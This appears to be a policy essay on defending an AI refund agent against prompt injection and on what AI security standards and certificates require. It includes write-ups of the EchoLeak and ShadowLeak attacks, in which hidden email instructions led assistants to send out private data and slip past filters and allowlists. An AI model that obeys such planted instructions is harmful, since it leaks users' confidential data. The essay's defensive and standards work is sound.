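Suppose someone updates the payment software and a configuration error removes the limit of one refund per account. The $200 ceiling still works. A thief spreads his 1,000 monthly messages evenly, which makes about 33 a day, and half of them succeed:

> 33 messages × 0.5 × $200 = $3,300 a day

He reaches $2,000 after about 14 and a half hours, so the retailer must notice the error and stop the payments within about 14 hours. If he starts at 6 p.m. on Friday, he will have taken about $8,700 by the time the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday.

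Fourteen hours may be too generous, because the thief doesn't have to spread his messages out. At one a minute, he would have $2,000 in 20 minutes and $100,000 in less than 17 hours. The retailer could limit each account to one message every eight hours. The thief could still write from all 10 accounts at once, but on average he wouldn't reach $2,000 until his second batch, eight hours later. However, an honest customer would also have to wait eight hours to answer a question from the agent.

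Faster detection seems better, and it depends on watching for the right thing. A second refund to the same account within 31 days is a much clearer sign of the theft than a rise in the daily number of refunds, because it should be impossible. The theft raises the daily number from 40 to about 56, which a busy day after a sale might also do, so an alarm on that number would work badly. With 10 accounts, the thief's 11th refund must go to an account that has already had one. If a separate program watches the payment log and stops all automatic refunds at that point, he gets at most $2,200. That program must have its own copy of the rule, or the same configuration error could disable both the limit and the alarm.

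The retailer can also look for the error before a thief finds it. Every hour, it can run the script that requests forbidden refunds on the live system, using its own account and card. The script will then detect the missing limit within an hour, during which the retailer would lose about $140 at the thief's steady pace.

### Logs, shutdown and rollback

Somebody has to work out what happened after an alarm, so for each refund the log should record the customer's email, the model's output, the tool calls, the payment software's decision and the versions in use. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The log will also contain the addresses that the retailer is trying to protect, so the retailer should give few people access and delete old entries.

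A customer's own logs may miss an attack on a rented service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent find private data in the inbox and send it to an attacker's web address. The agent sent the data from the service's servers, so monitoring on the victim's own computers might never have detected it. The flaw was reported in June 2025 and fixed in early August, and there is no evidence of a public campaign against victims. The service lacked a limit on where an agent could send data after reading private mail. Testers could have checked for this by putting an invented secret in a test inbox and watching whether it reached an outside server they controlled.

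The person on duty should be able to stop automatic refunds without asking a manager. If the agent saves $9,000 a month, an hour's unnecessary shutdown wastes about $12.50, while an hour of the theft costs $137.50, so stopping refunds makes sense when the chance of a real theft is above about 1 in 11. The agent can keep answering questions in the meantime unless the alarm concerns disclosure, in which case the person on duty should also turn off its lookup tool.

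Rollback means returning to the last version that passed its tests. It requires a saved copy of the instructions, filters and payment settings, and a supplier that still offers the old model. Rollback doesn't recover money, and it doesn't help if the old version has the same weakness. Staff should therefore save the logs first, search for other accounts that sent similar text, and try the attack on the old version before switching payments back on.

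### Changes that require new tests

Silent changes by a supplier are only one reason for old test results to stop applying. The retailer can decide in advance which change leads to which test:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, filter or instructions | The 400 regression cases, then expert attacks if the results have moved |
| New tool or wider permission | The security claim and the analysis of what a stranger could do, then expert attacks |
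| New data that the agent reads | A check of who can write to it, with test injections planted there |
| New payment or lookup software | The script of forbidden requests |
| New rules for opening accounts | The calculation of the largest possible loss |
| A newly published attack | That attack and several variations of it |

A new model doesn't weaken limits enforced in the payment software, so the agent can often keep paying small refunds while the tests run. But those limits may not cover a new tool, so the retailer should keep it switched off until somebody has worked out what a hijacked model could do with it.

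The last row applies even if nothing in the retailer's system has changed. Microsoft had a warning of this kind before the best-known prompt injection flaw of 2025.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal confidential data through it by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the stranger's email along with internal documents and followed the instructions hidden in the email. Its answer then made the employee's program send the confidential details to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything.

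The attack got past several of Microsoft's safeguards. The prompt injection filter missed the email because it was worded like a normal business request. Another filter removed links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing one. A list of approved web addresses should have blocked the outside server, but it included the address of a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from elsewhere, and the attack went through that service.

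The most important missing control was therefore a reliable limit on where data could go after Copilot read a stranger's email. Reddy and Gujral also recommend marking outside text to keep the model from obeying it. That might have stopped this email, but it is the same idea as Spotlighting, which fails against attackers who adapt.

Earlier testing could plausibly have found the gap. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the same product, reported in February 2024. That attack also began with an email and searched the victim's inbox, but the victim had to click a link before the data left. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. After such a report, testers could list every way an answer can trigger a request to another computer. They could then write a malicious answer themselves, instead of tricking the model into producing one, and check whether an invented secret reached a server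 outside the company. This test is easier to propose with hindsight, but it is the same kind of check as the retailer's script of forbidden refunds.

Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 on the standard scale from 0 to 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. A buyer who patches only flaws rated above 9 would have treated it as urgent under Microsoft's rating but not under the database's.

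### Reporting a flaw in an AI system

For about five months, Aim Security and Microsoft knew about EchoLeak, but Copilot's customers generally didn't. Keeping a flaw secret until it is repaired is normal practice in software, and it seems to have worked here. It works less well if the repair is slow or incomplete. An older paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that slow or incomplete repairs would be common in machine learning, because a patch often fixes only part of the flaw. It recommended informing users as well as vendors, so they could protect themselves in other ways. A vendor can warn users without publishing the attack, for example by advising them to disconnect email for a month.

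The same paper treated attacks on machine learning more as useful warnings than as practical threats. Such attacks are now a practical threat, at least to agents that read email from strangers.

*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) argues that attacks on AI fit neither of the existing reporting systems, one for AI incidents and the other for software flaws. Reports of AI incidents focus on harm. The OECD's common format has 29 fields, including who was harmed and how, but none about the attacker or the weakness. Reporting of software flaws relies on other people being able to inspect the software, but developers usually keep their models confidential. An attack may also work on many models, which makes it unclear who has to fix it. The paper calls for an independent body to oversee reports of attacks on AI. Of the nine collections it compares, five relied on public material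 such as news stories and research papers. A retailer therefore can't look up how often agents like its own lose money.

The retailer can at least make its own flaws easy to report. It could publish an address for reports, promise not to sue people who test in good faith on their own accounts, and say how soon it will reply. A useful report gives the exact text, the date, and the number of attempts and successes.

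Testing the repair also takes many attempts. If an attack worked once in 20 tries before the repair, it would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time even if the repair did nothing. The retailer would need 59 failures in a row to reduce that chance to 5%, and it should try reworded versions of the attack too.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Headlines prominently featured the company's internal AI tool. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report that Binance published five days after the theft.

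In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that somebody had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and after several fake interviews they sent him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and the AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves withdrawals.

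How much the AI tool contributed is disputed. Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used it to take control of the wallets, but in the timeline it plays a smaller part, nine days before the theft. In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, considers the use of the victim's own AI the only new element. He lists reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software among the other steps, and says of those steps, "None of it required a model". These accounts also don't establish that anyone fooled the model. The attackers may have used the tool just as the engineer could have, in which case better resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference.

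The most important missing control was probably at the withdrawal service. The thieves emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, and Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. Any limits the service had didn't stop the thieves from moving billions of dollars with one set of stolen credentials. No human could have reacted within four minutes. An hourly withdrawal limit enforced in code, or a second approval from a separate computer, would have given the staff time to react.

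Binance could have found this out earlier by giving testers an engineer's laptop, with all its permissions and AI tools, and asking them to reach the withdrawal service. Starting from the laptop skips the question of whether an engineer would fall for a fake interview. Evaluating only the AI model would have missed most of the problem. A drill could also have measured how long the staff needed to stop all withdrawals.

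By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted, so roughly 45% of the loss looked reversible. In *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, Cabral (2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. As the June infection showed, an attacker can still use what they have learned after passwords are reset. Segal suggests that other companies also take the cheap step of promising in advance not to punish anyone for reporting a mistake made while job hunting. A clerk at the retailer who has approved a suspicious refund needs the same promise, since each hour of delay in reporting it may cost $137.50.

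### What insurance and contracts transfer

Insurance can pay for stolen money, an investigation or a lawyer, but it can't make a leaked address secret again. It also does little for small, regular losses. A policy with a $5,000 deductible would never cover the losses from a thief who can take only $2,000 a month, but it might cover most of the $100,000 he could take after a configuration error.

Many firms assume their existing insurance covers AI because the policy doesn't mention it. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that it is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Its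 definition of generative AI includes any system that is trained on data and can produce text, so it would include the refund agent's emails.

PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI-related damage. Insurers may not use every exclusion they are allowed, and Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, notes that nobody will know how common the exclusions are until customers renew their policies.

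Cyber insurance fits the retailer's problem more closely. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most cyber insurers are clarifying their wording and few are adding exclusions. But these policies are usually written for security events such as unauthorised access, and an agent can cause a loss using access its owner gave it on purpose, as when a thief persuades the refund agent to pay. An insurer might call this a computer attack, ordinary fraud or a bad business decision, so before buying a policy the retailer should describe the case to the insurer and get written confirmation of whether it is covered.

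Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a new policy for smaller American businesses, available from 1 January 2027. Its examples include this case, an agent "manipulated into issuing fraudulent payments". The policy may cover money that the business loses through manipulation or failed controls and can't recover. It may also pay for AI usage charges that thieves run up with stolen credentials. Cover isn't guaranteed, so the retailer would have to read the limits and conditions.

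Insurers also want evidence. According to Adversa AI, the insurer QBE asks for access controls, monitoring, audit trails and defences against prompt injection that are already in place. Adversa AI also says that underwriters give better terms to applicants with test results and records of repairs. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because insurers have few past claims on which to base prices. The retailer's assurance case would serve as most of the application. It must be accurate, since an insurer may contest a claim if the retailer promised a limit per account and somebody had switched it off.

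Insurers also worry that a single message could work on every agent built on the same model, leading thousands of customers to claim in the same week. One shop can't solve this problem. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for such events, which would remove cover just when many shops needed it.

A contract can require the model's supplier to give notice of changes and newly discovered flaws, and to pay for some losses. Suppliers often limit that payment to the past year's fees. If the retailer pays $300 a month, the limit is $3,600, less than the thief could take in a weekend. The retailer is also still responsible to its own customers, as Air Canada was for its chatbot, whatever the supplier has agreed to pay.

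## What current standards require and what a usable one would add

A small shop can't negotiate much with its suppliers, so it would benefit from a security certificate with a definite meaning. Several organisations have published or drafted standards for AI security. A buyer can check whether each standard specifies which attacker the system must withstand, requires tests by attackers who adapt, and defines a failing result. The buyer can also check whether the assessor must be independent and whether a change to the system requires a new assessment.

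### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, adopted a general standard for AI security on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), has 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

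In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers shall test every system they release, and a company that deploys one shall test it before deployment. Both *should* use independent testers with relevant skills, and developers *should* test again after a major update. A company can therefore comply if its own staff test its agent once. The wording sets no minimum number of test emails, so three would count as a test, as would the retailer's 300.

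The standard doesn't specify an attacker or a pass mark. One provision requires systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" without limiting the attacker's skill or budget. For the reasons Herley gave, no test could show that a system does this. Under another provision, companies should choose protections in line with their costs and "corporate risk tolerance". Two shops with identical refund agents could both comply, even if one tolerated losses of $2,000 a month and the other $200,000.

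ETSI's standard is stronger on records. It requires developers to document where they got public training data and to release cryptographic fingerprints of the model components they hand over. It also requires operators to tell users before updating a model. But it only recommends logging changes to the system's hidden instructions, so a supplier could comply and still be unable to tell the retailer when those instructions changed.

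ETSI counts anyone who adapts an AI system as a developer, so the retailer probably has a developer's duties as well as an operator's. Developers who can't resolve a threat must tell the operator, who must tell the system's users. Nobody can fully fix prompt injection, so on a literal reading the retailer would have to warn its customers that a stranger's email may fool the refund agent.

### The EU AI Act and its missing standard

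Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and AI used for certain listed purposes, such as choosing job applicants. A refund agent is probably not a high-risk system.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to the listed purposes from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules in May 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies the European Commission had asked to write them, missed an April 2025 deadline and then an August 2025 one. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

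The delay matters because, under the Act, a system built to a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Article 15 does not define "appropriate", so in practice the cybersecurity standard will largely determine what the word means.

CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), still a draft under the name prEN 18282, comes closer than ETSI's standard to what a buyer needs. It has clauses on red-team testing, acceptance criteria, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and which events in a system's life trigger new tests. Its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protection achieves its goal.

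However, those criteria share a single page with the clause on red-team testing and the start of the documentation requirements. That is too little space for numerical limits for everything from hiring software to medical devices, so providers will presumably have to set most of them. Threats specific to generative AI get about a page, roughly half as much as data poisoning.

The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure, if it justifies the change in its documentation. Some flexibility is sensible when methods change every few months, but a provider could use this exception to avoid paying experts to attack its system.

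Public comment on the draft closed on 15 July, according to the German edition, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), which costs at least €149.80. Commenters may not see their objections reflected for some time, because CEN-CENELEC now allows a draft AI standard to skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, and leaves comments for the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this measure as exceptional and temporary. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

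### NIST's overlays

NIST maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls for organisations. An overlay adapts a selection of those controls to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to write overlays for AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. On 20 October 2026, the newest document it listed was still an outline from January.

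In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to release the first drafts by the end of June and to finish all the volumes in 2027, if it had the resources. The volume on agents comes last. The outline covers predictive AI, and its two examples are a system that forecasts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants. The retailer therefore has no overlay for its refund agent yet.

NIST's outline proposes controls such as least privilege, penetration testing and an analysis of each change's likely effects, and NIST plans to link every control to the relevant attacks in its catalogue. The outline assumes that the organisation already has NIST's baseline of controls for systems of moderate importance, which few small organisations will have. NIST's concept for the project also says that organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them. A supplier's claim to "follow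 the NIST overlays" will therefore mean little unless the supplier lists which controls it adopted and which it left out.

### ISO's guidance, OWASP's lists and a private certificate

ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), numbered 27090, was published on 14 October after four years of work. It explains how organisations of any size can detect and reduce attacks on AI systems. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultancy's summary, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. The standard contains guidance, not requirements, so a company can learn from it but can't sensibly claim to have passed it.

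The consultancy also criticises the standard for largely ignoring insider threats. Such insiders include the plugin supplier's employee who could feed the refund agent false order records.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models and has a separate list for agents. Prompt injection is first on the 2025 list for language models. The lists are good reminders of what to test, and ETSI's standard refers readers to OWASP's AI guidance under most of its principles. But a supplier that says it has "addressed the OWASP Top 10" may have done anything from running expert tests for a month to adding a paragraph to the agent's instructions.

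AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a company that connects certification with insurance. It combines a yearly audit with outside tests every three months, so its requirements for independence and renewal are stricter than those in the public documents. An insurer also has a reason to want accurate tests, because it pays when a certified agent fails. Still, the company earns money by selling certificates, and a scheme that failed most applicants would have few customers. The retailer should ask how long the testers worked, whether they could change their attacks in response to the agent, and what result would have made the agent fail.

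| Instrument | Stated attacker | Adaptive testing | Pass threshold | Independent assessment | Renewal after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | No | Testing required, method open | No | Recommended | New risk analysis required, new tests recommended |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Only "unauthorised third parties" | Not specified | "Appropriate" level | For some systems | Yes, after a substantial modification |
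| prEN 18282 (draft) | Clause on attacker's knowledge | Clause on red-team testing | Clause on acceptance criteria | No separate clause | Clause on events that trigger tests |
| NIST overlays (outline) | Links to catalogued attacks | Penetration testing proposed | Left to the organisation | Assumed from the general baseline | Analysis of each change |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Describes attacks | Guidance only | No | No | Guidance only |
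| OWASP lists | Describes risks | Advice only | No | No | No |
| AIUC-1 | Ask the certifier | Outside attack tests, method to be checked | Ask the certifier | Yes | Tests every quarter, audit every year |

The current standards are weakest on the pass threshold. ETSI and the AI Act either let the company decide what result is acceptable or describe it with a word like "appropriate", and the European draft covers the threshold in only part of a page. A company could satisfy several of these instruments without ever writing down a result that would stop it from deploying.

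### Auditors before standards

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made in September.

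An auditor hired in December will therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. "Internal controls" also usually means a company's own rules and checks, such as who may approve a release. An auditor could find all of these in order even if no one had tested a model by attacking it. To cover security, the January standards will have to specify the kind of attacker to test against and what result counts as failing.

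Illinois has gone further. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that a law signed in July makes it the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law specifies who assesses developers and how often, but not what counts as secure. If the auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, they will miss whatever it leaves out, such as a measurable threshold for safeguards. A developer may also release several new models between audits.

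Neither duty covers the refund agent. The auditors will visit the company that trained the model, but the retailer owns the payment software through which it could lose $100,000 in a weekend.

### What the certificate covers

A usable standard could begin with this clause:

The certificate states the system's version, tools and permissions; the attacker the system must withstand; the losses it must prevent; the period the certificate covers; and every untested assumption.

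The retailer's security claim already contains most of this, so writing it out might take a day. Hamin's draft catalogue of attacks, which NIST intends as a basis for other standards, could supply common terms for the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. If the scope isn't stated, a supplier can have its model certified and let buyers assume the certificate covers the agent.

The easiest way to game the clause is to assume the danger doesn't exist, as Microsoft did when it had Windows 2000 certified under the Common Criteria on the assumption that users would not be hostile. Printing the assumptions on the certificate's first page would help. The assessor should also try to disprove the most important assumption, which for the refund agent is that one person can open only 10 accounts.

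A shared profile for each type of product would leave suppliers less freedom to choose a convenient scope. Presenters at the ICC Conference in Rome proposed a modular profile for evaluating machine-learning systems under the Common Criteria, based on the list of AI-specific assets in prEN 18282. Testers would run ordinary penetration tests on those assets, whereas most current work concentrates on fooling the model. This approach is promising for the refund agent, whose most valuable assets are a payment account and an order database.

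### Levels for different attackers

The required level depends on the people, time and money an attacker would plausibly commit, and on the worst harm the system could cause.

RAND, a research organisation, has already set levels like these for protecting a model's parameters from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues describe five, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last:

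| RAND level | Attacker it should stop, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1 | One capable person with several days and $1,000 |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million |
| 4 | A hundred professionals with a year and $10 million |
| 5 | A thousand people with years and $1 billion |

RAND's protections don't carry over to the refund agent. They are meant to keep strangers out of the computers that store a model's parameters, but the agent has to read strangers' emails. RAND's method of describing an attacker by people, time and money is still useful for the agent.

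If a thief can take $2,000 a month from one shop, an attack that costs $10,000 pays for itself in five months, which suggests level 2. If 20 shops use the same agent, the thief can earn back the $10,000 in about a week and can justify spending much more on the attack. A popular product therefore needs a higher level than the same software used by a single shop. The level should also reflect the harm to victims, which can far exceed the thief's profit. A home address may be worth only a few dollars to a thief, but its exposure could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner, so the agent's access to addresses should raise the level too.

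Each level costs more than the one below, so suppliers will want the lowest. They might split a product into a "chat assistant" and a "payment helper", each with modest permissions, and have them certified separately. Standards bodies should base the level on what the connected parts can do together. They will also have to revise the budgets regularly, because automated attackers keep making the same attack cheaper.

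### Minimum evidence

Every applicant supplies the results of checking the limits enforced in code and testing against known attacks, along with records of its suppliers and changes. Above the lowest level, two independent teams also attack the whole system and a deliberately weakened copy of it.

The applicant would need several kinds of evidence because each kind misses something. A script can check the refund limit completely but won't find a forgotten gift-card tool. A team of attackers may find that tool but miss a backdoor in the model. The applicant would use Kaur's template to report tests that found no problems, and an assurance case to connect the evidence to the claim.

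Expert attackers account for most of the test's cost. A team that works 100 hours at $300 an hour and uses $5,000 of computing costs $35,000, so two teams cost $70,000. The refund agent saves $9,000 a month, and no sensible shop would spend almost eight months of those savings to protect against a thief who can take $2,000 a month. But if a supplier sold the same agent and payment software to 200 shops, the test would cost $350 per shop, and each shop would only have to check its own settings. At the lowest level, checks of the code and of known attacks should be enough, provided the code keeps the worst loss small and the agent can't reach other people's records.

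An applicant can game this clause by hiring weak testers and trying again after a failure. If each team would break a bad agent only half the time, the agent has a 25% chance of passing both teams' tests, and an applicant who runs the whole assessment four times has a 68% chance of passing at least once. Attacks on the weakened copy help expose weak testers. The standard should also require applicants to register every assessment before it starts, as medical researchers register trials, and to publish the failures along with the pass, so that repeated attempts are visible.

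### Reporting failures

> The holder reports every disclosed record, every loss above the stated limit and every successful attack to the certifier, whoever discovers it.

ETSI's standard already requires developers and operators to publish a way for outsiders to report flaws, but outsiders see few of the losses. Shops that rent the same model share its weaknesses, so a report of losses from one shop could protect the others. It would also begin to fill the gap in public records of agents' losses.

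Writing the reports might take a clerk two hours a month. Embarrassment and possible lawsuits are bigger deterrents, and they give the retailer a reason to call a theft a "customer dispute" or not to look for thefts at all. To make this harder, the report could include how many refunds the retailer paid and how many somebody checked afterwards. A report of no thefts gives the certifier some evidence if the shop checked 200 refunds, but not if it checked none. The certifier should also be more lenient when a retailer reports a loss promptly than when the certifier learns of it from a newspaper.

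### Assessors who don't depend on the applicant

The certifier assigns the assessors and pays them from a common fund. The assessors see the system's instructions, filters, logs and earlier test results, and may publish their findings after a fixed delay.

An assessor who needs repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Plants* (2013). Auditors whom the plants chose and paid reported many plants as just within the legal limit when they were over it. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they visited reduced their pollution.

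Security assessors do a different job but have the same conflict of interest, so the arrangement seems worth copying. Repeating one assessment in ten with a different team would add about 10% to the price, or $7,000 to a $70,000 test. Competent testers are scarce, and those who know a type of system best may have worked for its supplier. The rules might exclude anyone who has taken money from the applicant in the past two years, even though some assessments would then have to wait.

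A supplier can game a requirement for access more easily than one for independence, by giving the assessors a specially prepared copy of the agent that differs from the one customers use. The assessors should compare the two versions' fingerprints where they can, and run the script of forbidden refunds on the live system. Suppliers will object that outsiders could leak the agent's instructions and filters, but that risk is limited because the system is supposed to withstand an attacker who knows them.

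### Expiry

> The certificate lasts for one year. It lapses sooner if a listed part of the system changes and the holder does not repeat the matching tests.

Changes in a system's surroundings can matter as much as changes to its software. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine. The new images look slightly different from those the model learned from, so its answers may change even though the model is the same. This can also happen when a retailer starts accepting claims in Spanish, so the list of changes should include new languages and new data sources.

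With four model updates a year, repeating the whole assessment after each one would cost $280,000 for the two expert teams, more than the $108,000 the refund agent saves. Running the 400 regression cases costs about $40, at 10 cents each. It would make sense to run these after each update and bring the experts back only if the results get clearly worse or the agent gets a new tool. A certificate based on limits in code can remain valid after an update that would invalidate one based on the model's good behaviour.

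ETSI recommends new tests after a "major" update, which gives suppliers a reason to call every update minor. It would be better to run the cheap tests whenever the version identifier changes. Suppliers could still train a new model on the 400 cases until it passed them, so the certifier would have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

### Withdrawal

The certifier suspends the certificate when a second tester reproduces an attack that breaks a stated limit. A public register records the date of the suspension and the reason for it.

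A certificate that can't be withdrawn shows only that the system once passed. But a certifier that withdraws one loses a paying customer and risks a lawsuit. Requiring automatic suspension once someone reproduces a reported attack would leave the certifier less room to delay.

While the certificate is suspended, the refund agent can go back to drafting refunds for staff. Even if the drafts saved no money, a two-week suspension would cost the retailer about $4,200. A supplier with 200 shops would lose much more, and competitors might send in false reports to cause that loss, so a second tester has to reproduce the attack before the certificate is suspended. The second tester needs to be quick, because a thief who has found the same attack could use it in the meantime.

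Suppliers could also give up a certificate the day before its suspension and apply for a new one with a narrower scope. The register should therefore record voluntary surrenders and list a product's earlier certificates beside its current one, even if the product has been renamed.

### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

People who write standards disagree about how much a standard should specify in advance. If every refund agent had to keep a given attacker's takings below $2,000 a month, a shop owner could understand the certificate without hiring an expert. A regulator could fail an agent that let testers take $2,600 without arguing about what "appropriate" means. Careful suppliers would also benefit, because rivals couldn't undercut them by choosing a cheaper reading of a vague requirement. The EU already sets fixed limits on fraud rates for payment companies that want to skip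 identity checks.

But a threshold gives people a number to aim at, as the Gujarat auditors' many readings just inside the limit suggest. A supplier can also pass by luck. Suppose the standard allows an attack success rate of 1% on 300 emails. An agent whose true rate is 1.3% would pass about 45% of the time, and a supplier who tested it twice would get at least one pass about 70% of the time. The standard could instead require the upper confidence bound to be below 1%, but it would then reject many agents whose true rate is below 1%.

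A more serious objection is that the measured success rate of attacks depends on the attackers as well as the system, as it did for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. A system can therefore meet a threshold more easily if its testers are less skilled. If the standard prescribes a particular automated attacker to keep scores comparable, suppliers will train their models against it, and within a year the scores may be a poor guide to how well those models resist thieves.

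A single number also can't suit both an agent that hands out $5 vouchers and one that reads medical records. An experienced assessor can account for such differences and respond to a new attack the week it appears. The European draft allows for this judgement by letting providers justify alternative measures. But these judgements are hard to enforce. If a provider argues plausibly that expert attackers were not "reasonably attainable", a regulator has to show that the argument is wrong. Two honest assessors may also reach different conclusions, and applicants will soon learn which is more lenient.

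The better arguments seem to favour fixing some requirements in the standard and leaving others to judgement. Payment software either pays a forbidden second refund or it doesn't, so the standard can require zero such failures regardless of the attacker's skill. It can also set the minimum effort that testers spend at each level, since hours and dollars are easy to audit. Someone will still have to judge whether a team's methods were good enough and whether the evidence fits the claim.

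That leaves the tolerated loss, for which NIST's control catalogue has a useful device. An organisation-defined parameter is a blank in a requirement that each organisation fills in. The NIST outline allows an overlay to recommend values for these blanks. A security standard could similarly require every certificate to state a monthly loss limit without setting the same limit for everyone. The retailer might write $2,000 and a careless competitor $200,000, but anyone comparing the certificates would see the difference.

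This works for the retailer's own money but not for customers' addresses, because customers will never compare certificates before asking for a refund. A regulator would have to fill in the blank for losses that fall on people other than the retailer.
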